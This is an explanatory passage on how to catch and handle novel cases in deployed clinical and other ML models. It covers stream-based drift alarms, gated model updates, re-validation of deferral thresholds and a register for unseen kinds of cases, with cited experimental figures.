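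Many of the examples are things that nobody would think to mention to an AI team. One intensive care model suddenly became less accurate when its hospital changed its data storage software, because the new system recorded the same measurements slightly differently. A commercial melanoma detector's ability to clear harmless lesions varied by up to 40% depending on whether someone had marked the skin with a surgical pen. A dermatologist whose clinic starts marking lesions could report the change on the first day.

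Software can keep counts across cases that individuals can't. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated streams of cases for two small language models that choose from a list of options. When only the mix of correct answers changed, alarms based on confidence or on distance from familiar cases almost never detected the change, because each case still looked ordinary. Comparing the mix of the model's recent answers with its usual mix detected the change in 95% and 99% of streams, after about 36 cases. This method gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, against a target of 5%.

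Such an alarm compares about 50 cases at a time. In the running example, where one case in a thousand is novel, most groups of 50 contain none. Stream alarms can therefore detect a new camera or a wave of a new type of fraud, but detecting a single scar depends on the case-level detector or on someone reporting it.

Staff reports and alarms are most useful when each prompts a check of the other. If an alarm starts on a Tuesday, the committee can ask staff what changed that day. If a nurse reports a new camera and no alarm has sounded, the committee can have someone check the model's answers on the latest photographs. If those answers are wrong, the alarm should have sounded and needs fixing too. Staff will stop reporting if nothing happens, so the committee should tell whoever files a report what it found.

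Retraining is only one possible response. Finlayson and colleagues suggest correcting how data enter the model after a records update, recalibrating it when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining it when treatments change. For an unexpected event such as a new disease, their options include switching the model off temporarily. A clinic can do that the same day, while retraining requires labelled cases that may not exist yet.

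### Keeping an update only if it helps

Retraining on new cases can also make a model worse at old ones. Saeed and colleagues propose keeping an update only if it passes a test on a labelled batch. The updated model must beat the current one on new cases it did not train on, by a margin that chance would not easily explain, and must lose no more than 5 points of accuracy on earlier kinds of cases.

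They tried this on four successive batches of data, one of which contained nothing new. With the smaller of two models, the test rejected the update from that batch and accepted the other three in every run. Average accuracy ended at 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for other methods. Most of the gain came from how they trained the model, especially mixing in old examples, and removing the test lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

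An earlier version of their test updated the model only if its accuracy had fallen or its inputs had clearly changed. That version never triggered an update for the batch in which half the requests fitted none of the listed options, because the model did no worse there than before. Accuracy on that batch was 88% with the new test and 78% with the old one. For novel cases, it is better to test whether an update would help.

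The new test was too strict with the larger model. It used 80 cases and rejected a useful update in all three runs. Suppose an update corrects seven errors and introduces three, a net gain of 5 percentage points on 80 cases. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, at least seven of the ten changes would be corrections 17% of the time. The test requires this figure to be below 10%, so it rejects the update. With four times as many cases and the same proportions, the figure would be about 1% and the update would pass.

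Passing this test does not make the old deferral threshold safe. Saeed and colleagues set a new threshold for each kind of data after updating, using 160 labelled cases and aiming for at most 10% errors. For one kind of data, no threshold met the target, so the system abstained on every case. For another, it answered 1% to 7% of cases and got 27% to 40% of those wrong. A team should therefore repeat its validation after each update, including its measurements of people, because an update changes which cases people receive.

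### From novel case to known kind

The first scar to reach a dermatologist helps later patients only if someone records it as a scar that the model could not have diagnosed. The reviewer should make the first entry, while the details are fresh. It should include what triggered the deferral, what the model would have answered, why the case seemed new and which facts the reviewer used that the model lacked. The true diagnosis may arrive weeks later with a laboratory result, so someone has to add it to the entry.

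One named person should then maintain the register, because three reviewers may write "scar", "old surgical site" and "healed burn", and someone has to decide whether those are one kind or several. That person can also search for past cases with similar photographs that the model answered without deferring, in case those patients need a second look. The register also shows how many kinds have occurred only once, which the team needs for Turing's estimate of the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind.

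A single confirmed case justifies a temporary rule, such as sending every patient whose spot has been operated on before to a dermatologist. Returning those cases to the model takes much more evidence. In one of Saeed and colleagues' experiments, with 77 types of bank enquiry, the test rejected an update trained on 75 labelled examples and accepted one trained on 150. To show with 95% confidence that an updated model is right on at least 90% of scars, a team needs to test it on 29 further scars without an error. If scars make up 10 of every 100,000 cases, the team will need about 290,000 cases to collect those 29, and the dermatologist should keep deciding scar cases until then.
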